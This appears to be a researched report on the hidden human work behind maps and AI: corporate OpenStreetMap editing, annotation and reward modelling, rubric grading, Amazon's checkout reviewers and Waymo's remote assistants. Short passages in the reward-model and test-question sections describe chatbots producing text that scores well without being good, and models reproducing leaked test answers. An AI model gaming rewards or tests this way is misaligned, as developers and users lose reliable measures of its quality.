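Kilometres per editor doesn't reliably measure productivity. The figure for Mapbox, which sells maps based on OpenStreetMap, is almost nine times Apple's, but Mapbox had paid editors as early as 2014, and much of its team had since merged with Development Seed's. Teams also do different jobs, and checking one turn restriction may take longer than straightening a kilometre of road.

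Corporate editors changed about 1.7 million map features in 2015 and 9.9 million in 2018. They concentrated on roads. In the areas where they worked in 2018, everyone else still edited nearly 70% of all features but less than 30% of the road network. Bloomberg reported that Apple made almost 80% of all edits to existing roads that year, but Anderson and colleagues' figure applies only to places where Apple was active.

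By March 2020, corporate team members had made the most recent edit to nearly 17% of the world's road network, measured by length. Bloomberg misreported this as 17% of all edits. The figure also doesn't mean that companies drew 17% of the roads. If an employee adds a speed limit to a long road that a volunteer traced, the whole length counts as corporate until a volunteer edits the road again, for example to correct its name.

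Veselovsky and colleagues used their classifier's predictions to estimate that the corporate share of all edits grew from about 5% in 2018 to nearly 20% in the first half of 2021. Over the whole period, corporate edits made up 13% of the total, but 29% of edits to roads and only 3% of edits to amenities such as schools and cafés.

Then the companies began to edit less. Herfort (2024), in *Shifting trends in global evolution of corporate mapping in OSM*, tracked 24 companies through the hashtags on their changesets and found that Meta (Facebook's owner), Kaart and Apple accounted for most of the decline. Apple made 14 million edits in 2020, 12 million in 2021 and 4 million in 2022. A company that stopped using its hashtag would also appear to edit less, though it would be odd for several large teams to do so at about the same time. In 2025 Tockner, Herfort and colleagues, in *Corporate mapping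 in OpenStreetMap*, confirmed that corporate edits had fallen since 2021 even though more companies were taking part. They also found that 36 countries accounted for 88% of corporate activity between 2016 and 2024, and that companies mainly filled gaps in high- and medium-income countries.

Nobody has established why the large companies cut back. Herfort thought it unlikely that they had finished mapping the countries they cared about. Some mappers suspected that the companies were moving their efforts to the Overture Maps Foundation, but this is a poor explanation for most of the decline. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and TomTom launched Overture in 2022 to publish its own open map data, and some people on OpenStreetMap's forum feared it would replace the older project. The decline had begun before then, and Apple, which cut its editing sharply, was not one of the founders. Better software might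 also have reduced the need for editors, but a count of edits cannot show whether it did.

### Whether paid editors drive volunteers away

Volunteers object to corporate editing for several reasons, including bad edits. In late 2018 outsourced editors working for Grab overwrote volunteers' work in Thailand with incorrect data. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Taking a break and a call for help*, argued that paid mapping is not so different from automated bulk editing, because people carry out someone else's instructions, and that it should therefore meet a higher standard than ordinary mapping by hand. The comparison is a little harsh on editors who check their evidence, but the risk is real, because a hundred employees following a mistaken instruction can damage the map of a whole country, far more than the one neighbourhood a mistaken volunteer damages.

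Other objections would apply even if every edit were correct. Frederik Ramm, a longtime volunteer who also runs a mapping consultancy, told Bloomberg that the companies "don't map for the same reasons we do" and doubted that their goals could align with the volunteers'. Some mappers resent companies that use the map but keep their customers' location data to themselves. Others worry about control of the Foundation. A surge of membership applications in 2018 raised suspicions that a mapping company was trying to influence a board election. In August 2026 a mapper wrote in a diary entry that there would be little reason to spend time on OSM if doing so were "no different from contributing" to a commercial map service.

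Many volunteers feel otherwise. In the forum thread that prompted the diary entry, *Who Really Owns OpenStreetMap?*, one mapper was happy for companies to profit from the edits as long as no single company had exclusive use of them, and 41 people had liked the comment. Coast told Bloomberg that such disagreements are a fundamental part of this kind of project.

If the objections were driving people away, volunteer editing should fall where corporate editing rises. Tockner and colleagues looked for this in the United Arab Emirates, Colombia, Vietnam and Mexico and found no general tendency for corporate contributions to discourage other mappers. In the earlier version of the study, Herfort divided Colombia, Indonesia and the Emirates into small cells and compared the changes in both kinds of editing. In most places where one kind rose or fell strongly, the other did not change significantly.

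This is reasonably good evidence that volunteers did not leave en masse, but weaker evidence that none of them mind corporate mapping. According to HeiGIT's *New paper “Corporate Mapping in OpenStreetMap”*, a summary from the institute where the researchers work, much of the debate has taken place among traditional mappers in Western countries, and none of the countries studied in detail is in Western Europe or English-speaking North America, where such mappers are numerous. Edit counts also don't show whether people map out of enthusiasm or duty, so a volunteer who spends every evening repairing a company's mistakes would be counted as a very active mapper.

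Another worry is that shared maps may cover national chains better than other places. Quinn (2026), in *Global Contributors, Local Maps*, walked the two main commercial streets of Othello, a town of 9,001 people in Washington State, and compared 154 institutions with their entries in OpenStreetMap. Only 29 were correctly tagged as anything more than a building. Half of the national chain businesses were on the map, compared with only 12.5% of the other institutions. The missing places included the food bank and the police department.

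Companies had mostly improved Othello's roads, driveways and car parks, as one would expect from firms that need to route vehicles. Their role in the town was rather minor, and volunteers elsewhere made most of the bulk updates that added detail to the entries for large chains, so companies are not the main reason for the gap in its shop data. Companies also depended on local people for some of the data they wanted. While Mapbox's staff were correcting road junctions, a mapper from Washington State added turn restrictions and traffic signals, which would have been hard to find in satellite images.

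### Roads that software proposes

Software now does part of the drawing. Usually, a model trained on satellite images looks for roads that are missing from the map and proposes a line for each. An editor sees the line on top of the image and accepts, fixes or rejects it. Fixing might mean moving a bend, connecting the line to the next road or changing a "street" to a farm track. The editor rejects lines that follow things that only look like roads from above, such as a dry stream bed.

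Facebook was an early user of this method. Its model searched satellite images of Thailand for roads, and according to Anderson and colleagues, a human editor reviewed each one before it entered OpenStreetMap. The project added 515,306 kilometres of road. Microsoft used a similar technique to extract 125 million building outlines in the United States.

Editors still need to use judgment, but their job has shifted from tracing roads to reviewing lines proposed by a model. Accepting a good proposal takes one click instead of the many needed to trace a winding road. Accepting a bad one is just as quick, so an editor who has just seen fifty correct lines may well accept an incorrect one. Reviewing proposals also doesn't reveal roads the model missed, so someone has to notice those gaps.

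*A Deep Dive into OpenStreetMap Research Since its Inception (2008-2024)* (2026) describes the same shift for volunteers who use RapiD, an editing program that offers AI proposals. The software handles geometry on a large scale, and people move towards checking and supervision. The review suggests that people should concentrate on what is hard to capture by machine, such as local knowledge and the attributes of places. It also warns that volunteers may come to feel like unpaid data annotators. That description fits people who used to draw maps as a hobby and now approve the software's proposals. In Othello, though, volunteers still have plenty of local detail to add, such as the names of the shops on the main street.

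### TomTom's job cuts

In June 2022 TomTom, a Dutch company that sells maps to carmakers and technology firms, said that an automated mapmaking platform had reduced its need for map staff and would affect about 500 jobs in its Maps unit, around 10% of the company's workforce (TomTom, 2022). Marc Hesselink, an analyst at the bank ING, expected the cuts to fall on relatively lower-paid workers, according to BusinessLIVE's *TomTom to lay off 500 as it improves automated map-making* (2022). That would fit a reduction in manual editing better than one in engineering.

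The explanation comes from TomTom's own statement to investors, which included no figures for how many edits the platform made or how many still needed a person. Harold Goddijn, then the chief executive, credited "higher levels of automation and the integration of a variety of digital sources", so even by the company's account, software was only part of the reason. TomTom's current map, Orbis, takes data from OpenStreetMap and Overture, among other sources. A road that a TomTom employee would once have drawn may now come from a volunteer or an editor paid by Apple. To that extent, TomTom replaced its editors with other people, and the 500 job cuts overstate what its software can do.

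The next large cut is even weaker evidence about map editing. TomTom (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would eliminate 300 roles as it "embraces artificial intelligence", but the roles were in sales, support and the units that build applications on top of the map. The company also had financial reasons for the cut. *Tomtom navigates 300 job cuts in AI-driven restructuring* (Roos, 2025) reported that TomTom had lost €17 million in 2024 and expected lower revenue in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 revenue fell again, to €129.2 million from €140.4 million a year earlier, but operating profit rose. TomTom attributed the rise to a higher margin and lower operating expenses after the reorganisation (de Rozario, 2026, *TomTom's reorganization boosts operating profit in Q1*).

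If 500 people were about 10% of TomTom's workforce in 2022, the company had roughly 5,000 employees. By January 2026 it reported 3,300 (TomTom, 2026). The two announced cuts account for fewer than half of the jobs that disappeared, and the totals don't show how many of the others involved editing maps.

*Mapmaking in the AI age*, by TomTom staff writer Bansal (2025), is the company's most detailed description of how it works now. Cameras and other sensors on vehicles record what is on the road, and software compares the observations with 30 years of older data and turns them into edits. The people Bansal mentions are data scientists and machine-learning engineers, who improve the algorithms and keep them "in check". Bansal also describes checks on the quality and licensing of incoming data, and addresses that TomTom acquires country by country, which presumably involves some negotiation.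 Bansal refers to "human oversight" but doesn't explain who decides when two sources disagree about a street.

By this account, the people still working on TomTom's map mostly supervise the system instead of drawing individual roads. That is plausible for road geometry. In January 2026 the company said its automated process could already supply the layout of individual lanes across Germany, which would take a very large team to do by hand. Bansal's claim that the engineers ensure "no errors make it onto the map" is marketing, since no map of 90 million kilometres of road is free of errors. TomTom may still employ people to repair individual streets, or pay a vendor to do it, without mentioning them in an article about AI.

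## How people label and grade data for AI models

Routing software directly reads the records that map editors change, so an incorrect turn restriction misleads drivers at one junction. AI developers use labels to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and the finished model runs without the labels. One wrong label among thousands usually changes almost nothing, but a mistake that annotators make consistently can affect everything the model does.

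### Outlines, example answers and test questions

For a driving system, annotators outline every pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle in camera images. The model draws its own outlines on the same images, and training changes its parameters so that the two sets match better. A common measure of the match is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If each outline encloses 100 pixels and they share 80, together they cover 120, so the score is 80/120, or about 0.67. The calculation treats the annotator's outline as correct. If annotators habitually include a pedestrian's shadow, the model will learn to include shadows too.

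Chatbots learn partly from example answers. In supervised fine-tuning, a person writes a good response to a request, and training makes the model more likely to produce that response. Writing good examples is slow, so developers also have people judge answers that the model has written.

Annotators also write test questions, with the correct answers or a method for grading. Developers have to keep these out of the training data, because a model trained on them may just reproduce the answers. This separation can fail when one vendor supplies both the tests and the training data. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on China's AI data industry, alleges that data companies set up their own model rankings and then sell developers practice material from the same source as the tests. The article draws partly on unnamed industry sources, so it is hard to know how common this is.

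### How a choice becomes a reward

Choosing the better of two answers is usually quicker than writing one. To use such choices, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a number. If it gives answer A the reward *a* and answer B the reward *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence summary of a contract. Answer A has two sentences, answer B has six elegant ones, and the annotator chooses A. If the reward model gave A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 2, it predicted only a 27% chance of that choice. Training therefore raises A's reward and lowers B's. If this swaps the two rewards, the predicted chance rises to 73%. This chance depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

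After training on many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has judged. The chatbot then writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's original version, because the chatbot might otherwise produce odd text that scores well but that no person would like. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the compared pairs of answers.

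A bare choice between two answers doesn't record the annotator's reason. The annotator may have chosen A because it was short, or because they spotted an error in B. The reward model can only infer the reason from many other comparisons, and if annotators tend to favour confident answers, it will learn to reward confidence.

### Scoring an answer with a rubric

With a rubric, people write the reasons down before anyone grades. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a fever and a stiff neck that began this morning, and asks what to take. These symptoms can be signs of meningitis, so a short rubric might be:

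| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | +10 |
| Mentions other warning signs, such as a rash or confusion | +5 |
| Says the symptoms are probably harmless | −8 |

One answer says the illness is probably flu, recommends paracetamol and suggests calling a doctor if a rash or confusion develops. It gains 5 points and loses 8, scoring −3 out of a possible 15. Another answer tells the user to go straight to an emergency department but mentions no other signs, and scores 10 out of 15 (67%). A layperson might well have preferred the first answer because it is calmer and answers the question.

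The penalties let a rubric treat a dangerous error differently from an omission. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a project to train a medical model with rubrics, used a scale from −10 to +10 and reserved −10 to −8 for potentially life-threatening errors. The wording of a criterion also affects the score. A sample criterion in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) gives seven points to an answer that "mentions all key symptoms: fever, rash, and nausea". On a strict reading, an answer with two of the three symptoms gets no points, the same as an answer with none. Three separate criteria, one for each symptom, would give partial credit.

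The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. It involved 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. The typical summary had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all the criteria described content that an answer should avoid. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model graded the summaries, with a separate request for each of the 41,180 criteria. HealthBench also includes 60,896 grades by physicians, which researchers can use to check whether a model applies the criteria as a physician would.

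Writing rubrics takes a lot of expert time. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics, or almost 18 minutes each. They found it hardest to write criteria for treatment plans, for who had said what, and for patients' emotions. Several projects now have a language model write the first draft. In *MedRealMM* (2026), physicians pointed out missing criteria and wrong weights, and the model revised its draft until they had no more objections. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts voted on each proposed item, and at least two had to vote to keep it. Voting on proposed items does not reveal what the model left out, just as reviewing roads proposed by software does not show map editors which roads it missed.

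### A batch of video captions, from instructions to rejection

Few companies publish how they check annotators' work, but some researchers do. For *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected very detailed captions for about 4,000 short video clips. Developers can use such captions to train models that describe or generate videos.

The researchers spent a year on the instructions alone, working with more than 100 filmmakers, game designers and other professionals to define about 200 visual terms, with rules for borderline cases. They did this because untrained crowd workers had made mistakes in a comparison batch, where they were told little more than to describe the subject, background, motion and camera in detail. The workers called ordinary high shots "bird's-eye views", which should look straight down, and one described a building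 as a circular tower because a fisheye lens had bent its walls.

To qualify, the more than 600 applicants had to study the definitions and pass multiple-choice exams covering over 150 videos. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many passed, roughly 100 and 50, but about 20 people ended up writing captions and about eight reviewing them. A new annotator typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy. Cen and colleagues call this training the project's largest single cost and the main reason they stopped at 4,000 videos.

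After people had marked which visual terms applied to a clip, a model drafted a caption, an annotator wrote a critique of it, and the model revised the draft. In one draft, a surfer started out kneeling and had a red patch on his shorts. The annotator replied that he crouched first and then knelt, and that there was no patch. One round of critique was enough in 95% of cases. The work took about 15 minutes per video, the same as crowd workers had needed to write captions from scratch, but the captions averaged 405 words instead of 110.

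A reviewer then checked every critique and caption. Pay for a set of ten videos depended on how accurate the annotator had been:

| Annotator's accuracy | Annotator's pay | Reviewer's pay |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% on every task | $35 | $15 |
| Lowest task between 70% and 90% | $30 | $20 |
| Falls to 70% | $25 | $25 |
| Falls to 50% | $20 | $30 |
| Falls to 30% | $15 | $35 |

Each row adds up to $50, so every dollar that an annotator loses goes to the reviewer. This encourages annotators to be careful and reviewers to look hard for mistakes, but it also encourages reviewers to report mistakes that aren't there. To guard against this, managers carried out random audits. A reviewer who had made major errors had to redo the batch, and three such incidents led to suspension. Annotators could also see the corrections to their work and appeal against them. The base rate of $30 comes to about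 $12 an hour at 15 minutes a video, which is low for people with months of specialised training.

The second check made a large difference. A model trained on the data scored corrected captions above the drafts in 89.8% of pairs when a reviewer had checked the critiques, and in 73.1% when nobody had. When the researchers deliberately put errors into the critiques, the figure dropped to 47.1%, slightly worse than chance. These comparisons are convincing because the researchers used the same test for every version. The claim that the trained model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at captioning is weaker, because the test gave higher scores to wording close to the project's own captions, and Gemini had not trained on them.

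Commercial buyers have less control because vendors may subcontract the work. 虎嗅网 describes an order worth 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) that was subcontracted repeatedly until the price per item was only 1.5 to 3 yuan. Someone labelled the first 5% of the data carefully and padded out the rest. A client who checked only the beginning would have accepted the batch, but a random sample of just five items would almost certainly have exposed the padding. Some buyers now test each vendor's data by training a model with and without it, and permanently drop vendors whose data does not help. This catches data that looks fine but does not improve the model. The test gives buyers little information about which annotator was at fault, so careful workers can lose a client along with careless ones.

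### Why developers now hire professionals

Academic research on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, has shifted from crowd workers towards expert annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers. Crowd workers did 46.7% of the tasks in papers from 2018 to 2021 and 25.0% in papers from 2022 to 2025. Over the same period, the share done by annotators with specialised knowledge rose from 19.2% to 37.2%.

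Vendors describe a similar change. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test models, recalls "a giant transition away from the low-skilled crowdsourcing era" around 2024. Mercor has an interest in saying so because it sells expert labour, but the claim is plausible. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a dog. As models improve, however, more of their remaining mistakes are ones only a specialist would notice, such as a contract clause a court would not enforce.

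OpenAI's GDPval shows how much professional work a single test can now require. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task then went through an average of five human reviews. Other professionals graded the results by comparing a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, although they could sometimes guess, for instance when xAI's model Grok mentioned its own name.

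Comparing a model's work with a human's took a grader more than an hour on average. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, each model produced three attempts and three people graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. When other experts regraded work by OpenAI's GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they rated GPT-5's version better about 23% of the time. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, but the researchers do not consider it a full substitute. Such work often has no single correct answer, so hiring better experts would only partly fix the disagreement among graders.

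Companies that supply professionals to AI developers have grown quickly. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, and paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes Mercor and similar platforms placing doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI developers. The six largest Chinese developers also spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate relayed in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

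Developers also want records of people doing their jobs. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that one record of a user's actions costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a record of a complete work process about 10,000 yuan. In August 2026 Mercor was looking to buy the code, Slack messages, emails and meeting recordings of start-ups that had failed or been acquired, according to 新浪网's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026). The employees who wrote those messages were not annotators, and most presumably never expected to help train a model.

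### Where a program can do the grading

For some tasks, a program can grade a model's answers instead of a person. If the model writes a function to sort a list, the program can run it on test lists and check the results. It can also compare the model's answer to a maths problem with a known solution. The result can serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and a computer can run millions of these checks without the fatigue or preference for elegant prose that can affect human graders. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, notes that reinforcement learning has worked best for language models in areas with clear checks like these.

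To extend this beyond code and maths, developers buy environments, which are practice versions of software where a model can attempt tasks. In a copy of a shopping website, for example, a program can check whether the model put the right item in the basket. SemiAnalysis reports that such copies often cost about $20,000 per website and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe environments as central to how leading developers train models. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Mercor has bought Deeptune, which builds environments, as Riley reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026).

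Automatic checks reduce the need for human grading, but people still have to decide what the program should check, and it is easy to get this wrong. SWE-bench Verified was a popular test in which models repaired real software and a program ran tests on the repairs. OpenAI stopped using it after finding substantial flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, 虎嗅网 reported. A faulty test is worse than a careless grader in that it makes the same mistake every time. Automatic checks also miss whatever nobody thought to test, such as whether another programmer could understand the code.

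### What research papers disclose about annotators

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers gave the annotators' level of expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but this figure automatically counts tasks that needed no special knowledge as reported. Excluding those tasks, papers from 2018 to 2021 disclosed expertise for 66% of tasks, and papers from 2022 to 2025 for 80%.

Disclosure of pay has improved more but started from a lower level. The share of tasks for which papers did not mention whether annotators were paid fell from 62.5% in the earlier period to 36.7% in the later one. The share for which they gave an amount rose from 18.1% to 31.8%. Annotators may have been paid even when a paper does not mention it, but readers cannot tell whether the annotators had any reason to take their time.

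The figures for pay are more reliable than those for expertise. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the information and checked it against 72 tasks that people had examined by hand. The model matched the agreed human answer 90.6% of the time on the payment rate but only 53.1% of the time on expertise. Two people reading the same papers agreed on expertise only 52.1% of the time, which suggests that many papers describe their annotators too vaguely to classify. The sample also favours papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract, so disclosure across the field may be worse.

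Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output gave fewer details than papers that built datasets, even though claims that one model beats another often depend on those evaluations. Annotator training is one of the details most often missing. It was the largest cost of the video-captioning project, yet papers reported any for only 18.7% of tasks.

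## People behind services sold as automatic

Annotators who build a training set usually finish before customers use the model. In some services, though, people also work during or soon after each purchase, order or car journey. Companies have sold several of these services as automatic. It can be hard to tell how much of the work people do, because companies count it in different ways or keep the figures secret.

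### How a case reaches a person

In a shop without tills, for example, cameras and shelf sensors record a customer picking up a pot of yoghurt. Software then identifies the product and estimates how likely its answer is to be correct. If the estimate is 99% for strawberry yoghurt, the software adds the pot to the bill. If the customer's hand hid the label and the estimate is only 60%, the software sends the video clip to a person, who identifies the flavour for the bill. The company can also store the clip and the person's answer as a labelled example for training the next version of the software.

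The company sets the confidence threshold above which the software acts without a person. Suppose the software sends 300 of every 1,000 purchases to a person when the threshold is 95%, and 100 when it is 80%. Lowering the threshold cuts the intervention rate, the share of transactions in which a person reviews, decides or acts, from 30% to 10%. The software is no better, and more customers get a wrong bill, so an intervention rate means little without the error rate. A wrong decision made above the threshold reaches a person only if the company also checks a random sample or the customer complains.

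A person can also be asked to help when the software fails outright. A program that fills in online order forms may stop when a shop redesigns its checkout page, or a lorry may block a driverless car's lane.

The person's role varies. Reviewers check shop videos after the event and may finish after the customer has got home. Advisers answer a question or suggest a route, but the machine stays in control and can reject their advice. Operators do the task themselves, by typing in an order or steering a car.

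These services differ in what happens when no person is available to help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told a US senator that a truck should stay safe even if its request for help gets no response, for instance by pulling off the freeway. A shop can send a receipt an hour late if nobody is available, but a service that needs a person to type in every order stops.

Delay matters most when someone drives remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond lag can make remote driving dangerous. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about four metres in that time. No study or federal standard has established how much lag would make remote advice dangerous.

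### What a person adds to the cost

The average cost of a transaction is roughly

c + r × t × w / 60,

where *c* is the cost of running the machine, *r* the intervention rate, *t* the minutes a person spends on each case and *w* the hourly wage. If people handle 70% of transactions and take two minutes each, labour costs $0.14 per transaction at $6 an hour and $0.70 at $30.

The table shows what a company with ten million transactions a year would save if better software cut the intervention rate to 5%. The two lowest wages in the table are about $1.10 an hour, earned by data workers in Kenya, and about $2.20, earned by those at outsourcing firms in India. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (2026) reports both figures from International Labour Organization surveys in 2022 and 2023.

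| Hourly wage | Labour per transaction at 70% | Labour per transaction at 5% | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | $0.026 | $0.002 | $0.24 million |
| $2.20 | $0.051 | $0.004 | $0.48 million |
| $6 | $0.14 | $0.01 | $1.3 million |
| $30 | $0.70 | $0.05 | $6.5 million |

If the better software cost $3 million to develop, a company paying $30 an hour would recover the money in under six months. At $6 an hour it would take more than two years, and at $2.20 more than six years, by which time the software might be obsolete. To save money, a company with access to cheap labour may therefore keep people in a job that software could do. Outsiders may mistake this choice for a limit of the technology.

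Cheap labour discourages automation less as a service grows. With 100 million transactions a year, even the company paying $6 would save $13 million by automating. A company can reasonably start a service with people and automate it once it has enough customers, so cheap labour is more likely to delay automation than to prevent it.

The formula leaves out the time workers spend waiting for requests. If they are busy only half the time, each case costs twice as much. It also leaves out the margin vendors add for offices and supervisors. The minutes per case are likely to rise as the rate falls, because software tends to take over the easy cases first. If cutting the rate to 5% left only problems that took six minutes each, labour at $6 an hour would cost $0.03 per transaction instead of $0.01. Better software may also need more computing power, which would raise *c*.

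The formula does not include the consequences of mistakes either. A company can refund a customer for a wrong bill, but a wrong answer to a driverless car can injure someone, and a company that fears this may keep people involved whatever they cost. The formula also leaves out the value of the stored answers as training data, which can make a review worth paying for even when the machine was probably right.

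### Amazon's shops without tills

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets customers take goods off the shelf and leave without scanning anything. In May 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that in mid-2022 Amazon had over 1,000 staff in India who labelled footage to train the system and checked some of the purchases. The story attracted little notice until it went viral almost a year later. By then, Wayt wrote in The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024), other media had distorted it. In a popular version, people in India watched customers as they shopped.

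In mid-2022, Amazon's checkout system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of between 20 and 50, according to the summary of the original report in DeepLearning.AI's *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*. Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review* instead describes workers verifying up to 700 of every 1,000 sales. If a confusing visit needs several reviews, people checked fewer than 70% of sales, though probably still a large share.

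Amazon (2024) called the reports "erroneous". It said its staff annotate real and computer-generated shopping data to improve the system, and that the software produces receipts automatically, without staff watching live video. In a statement quoted by Outsource Accelerator, Amazon added that staff may also validate "a small minority of shopping visits" when the software cannot identify someone's purchases with complete confidence.

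Amazon and The Information disagree less than the word "erroneous" suggests. Amazon denied that people watch shoppers live, but The Information's own account of its story doesn't claim that they do. It mentions labelling and double-checking. *Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*, from the trade site Telecoms.com, also concluded that people had probably reviewed videos afterwards. Amazon disputed the reported number of staff in India, but acknowledged to The Information that they label footage and validate some transactions.

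How often they do so is still disputed. The 700 reviews date from mid-2022 and the "small minority" from 2024, so both could be accurate if the system had improved a great deal. Amazon may also have been counting only the reviews that could change a bill, while the 700 may have included some done mainly for training. A rate for 2024 would have done much to settle the question, but Amazon's rebuttal did not include one.

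The story about a thousand people behind Just Walk Out spread as Amazon was replacing the system in its large grocery shops with Dash Cart, a trolley that shows a running total. Amazon said it made the change because people doing a big weekly shop want to see what they are spending. The Information also found that the system had improved more slowly than Amazon expected, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary.

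Large baskets would be difficult for a system like Just Walk Out. If each item had a 2% chance of needing a human check, a visit to buy three items would need at least one check about 6% of the time, and a visit to buy forty items about 55% of the time. Amazon kept Just Walk Out for small shops, such as those in stadiums and airports, and planned to open more of them. Moving to small shops could have lowered the share of visits that people checked, even with the same software.

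### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In February 2026 Democratic senator Edward Markey wrote to Waymo and six other developers of self-driving vehicles, asking about the people who help the vehicles remotely. The next day Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines, as Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

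In its reply to Markey, dated 17 February, Waymo says its assistants respond to requests from cars rather than watching them for trouble. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which software matches with an available assistant who has the right certificate. An answer arrives within seconds on average. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way round an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself while it waits, and often resolves the question before anyone replies. It can also delay following the advice or reject it. Waymo describes a car that received a suggested route but waited because a cyclist was about to cross that route.

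Waymo says the assistants never steer. The closest thing to remote driving is a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move forward at two miles an hour, to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any moment for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. It has two centres in the United States, in Arizona and Michigan, and two in the Philippines, with roughly half of the assistants in each country. A senior team that deals with collisions and the police is based entirely in the United States. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gave the public the same total, along with a figure of more than 400,000 rides a week.

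These figures give an upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride, including waiting time. If half earned $30 an hour and half $6, their wages would add about 53 cents to the cost of each ride. These wages are illustrative because Waymo did not disclose pay, but the result suggests that a car with remote assistance needs only a small part of a driver's labour.

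However, the number of staff is not enough to work out how often people help. Waymo's numbers fit a service in which each ride involves two half-minute requests and assistants are busy just over half the time. They also fit a service in which one ride in ten involves a five-minute problem and assistants are busy for little more than a quarter of their shifts. Passengers might reasonably feel differently about the two.

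All seven companies refused to give the frequency Markey had asked for. Waymo wrote that improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile but gave no figure for any year. It also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, partly because the cars settle most requests themselves before a person answers. This is a fair objection to publishing only that number, but Waymo could also publish how many requests a person answered and how many answers changed what the car did.

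May Mobility, another of the seven, objected that companies measure assistance differently, so comparing their figures could mislead. One company's figures would still be useful from year to year if it kept the same definition. A better reason for caution is that publishing the rate might tempt companies to make their cars request help less often. Waymo's cars sometimes send a request as a precaution even when they could confidently proceed, and a company that wanted a lower rate could remove such requests. Publishing crashes and traffic violations alongside the requests would make such a change harder to hide.

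All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office's report cites a National Transportation Safety Board case that casts doubt on this. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that the ability to reject advice is not always enough. A car can refuse a route if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it sent because its software was uncertain.

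Markey's office also criticised the use of assistants abroad, which it found only at Waymo. The median one-way delay for messages between a car and an assistant was 250 milliseconds for assistants overseas and 150 milliseconds for those in the United States. The extra tenth of a second would matter a great deal to someone steering, but much less to someone who takes several seconds to read and answer a question. The objection that these overseas assistants need not hold an American driving licence therefore seems more serious. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules.

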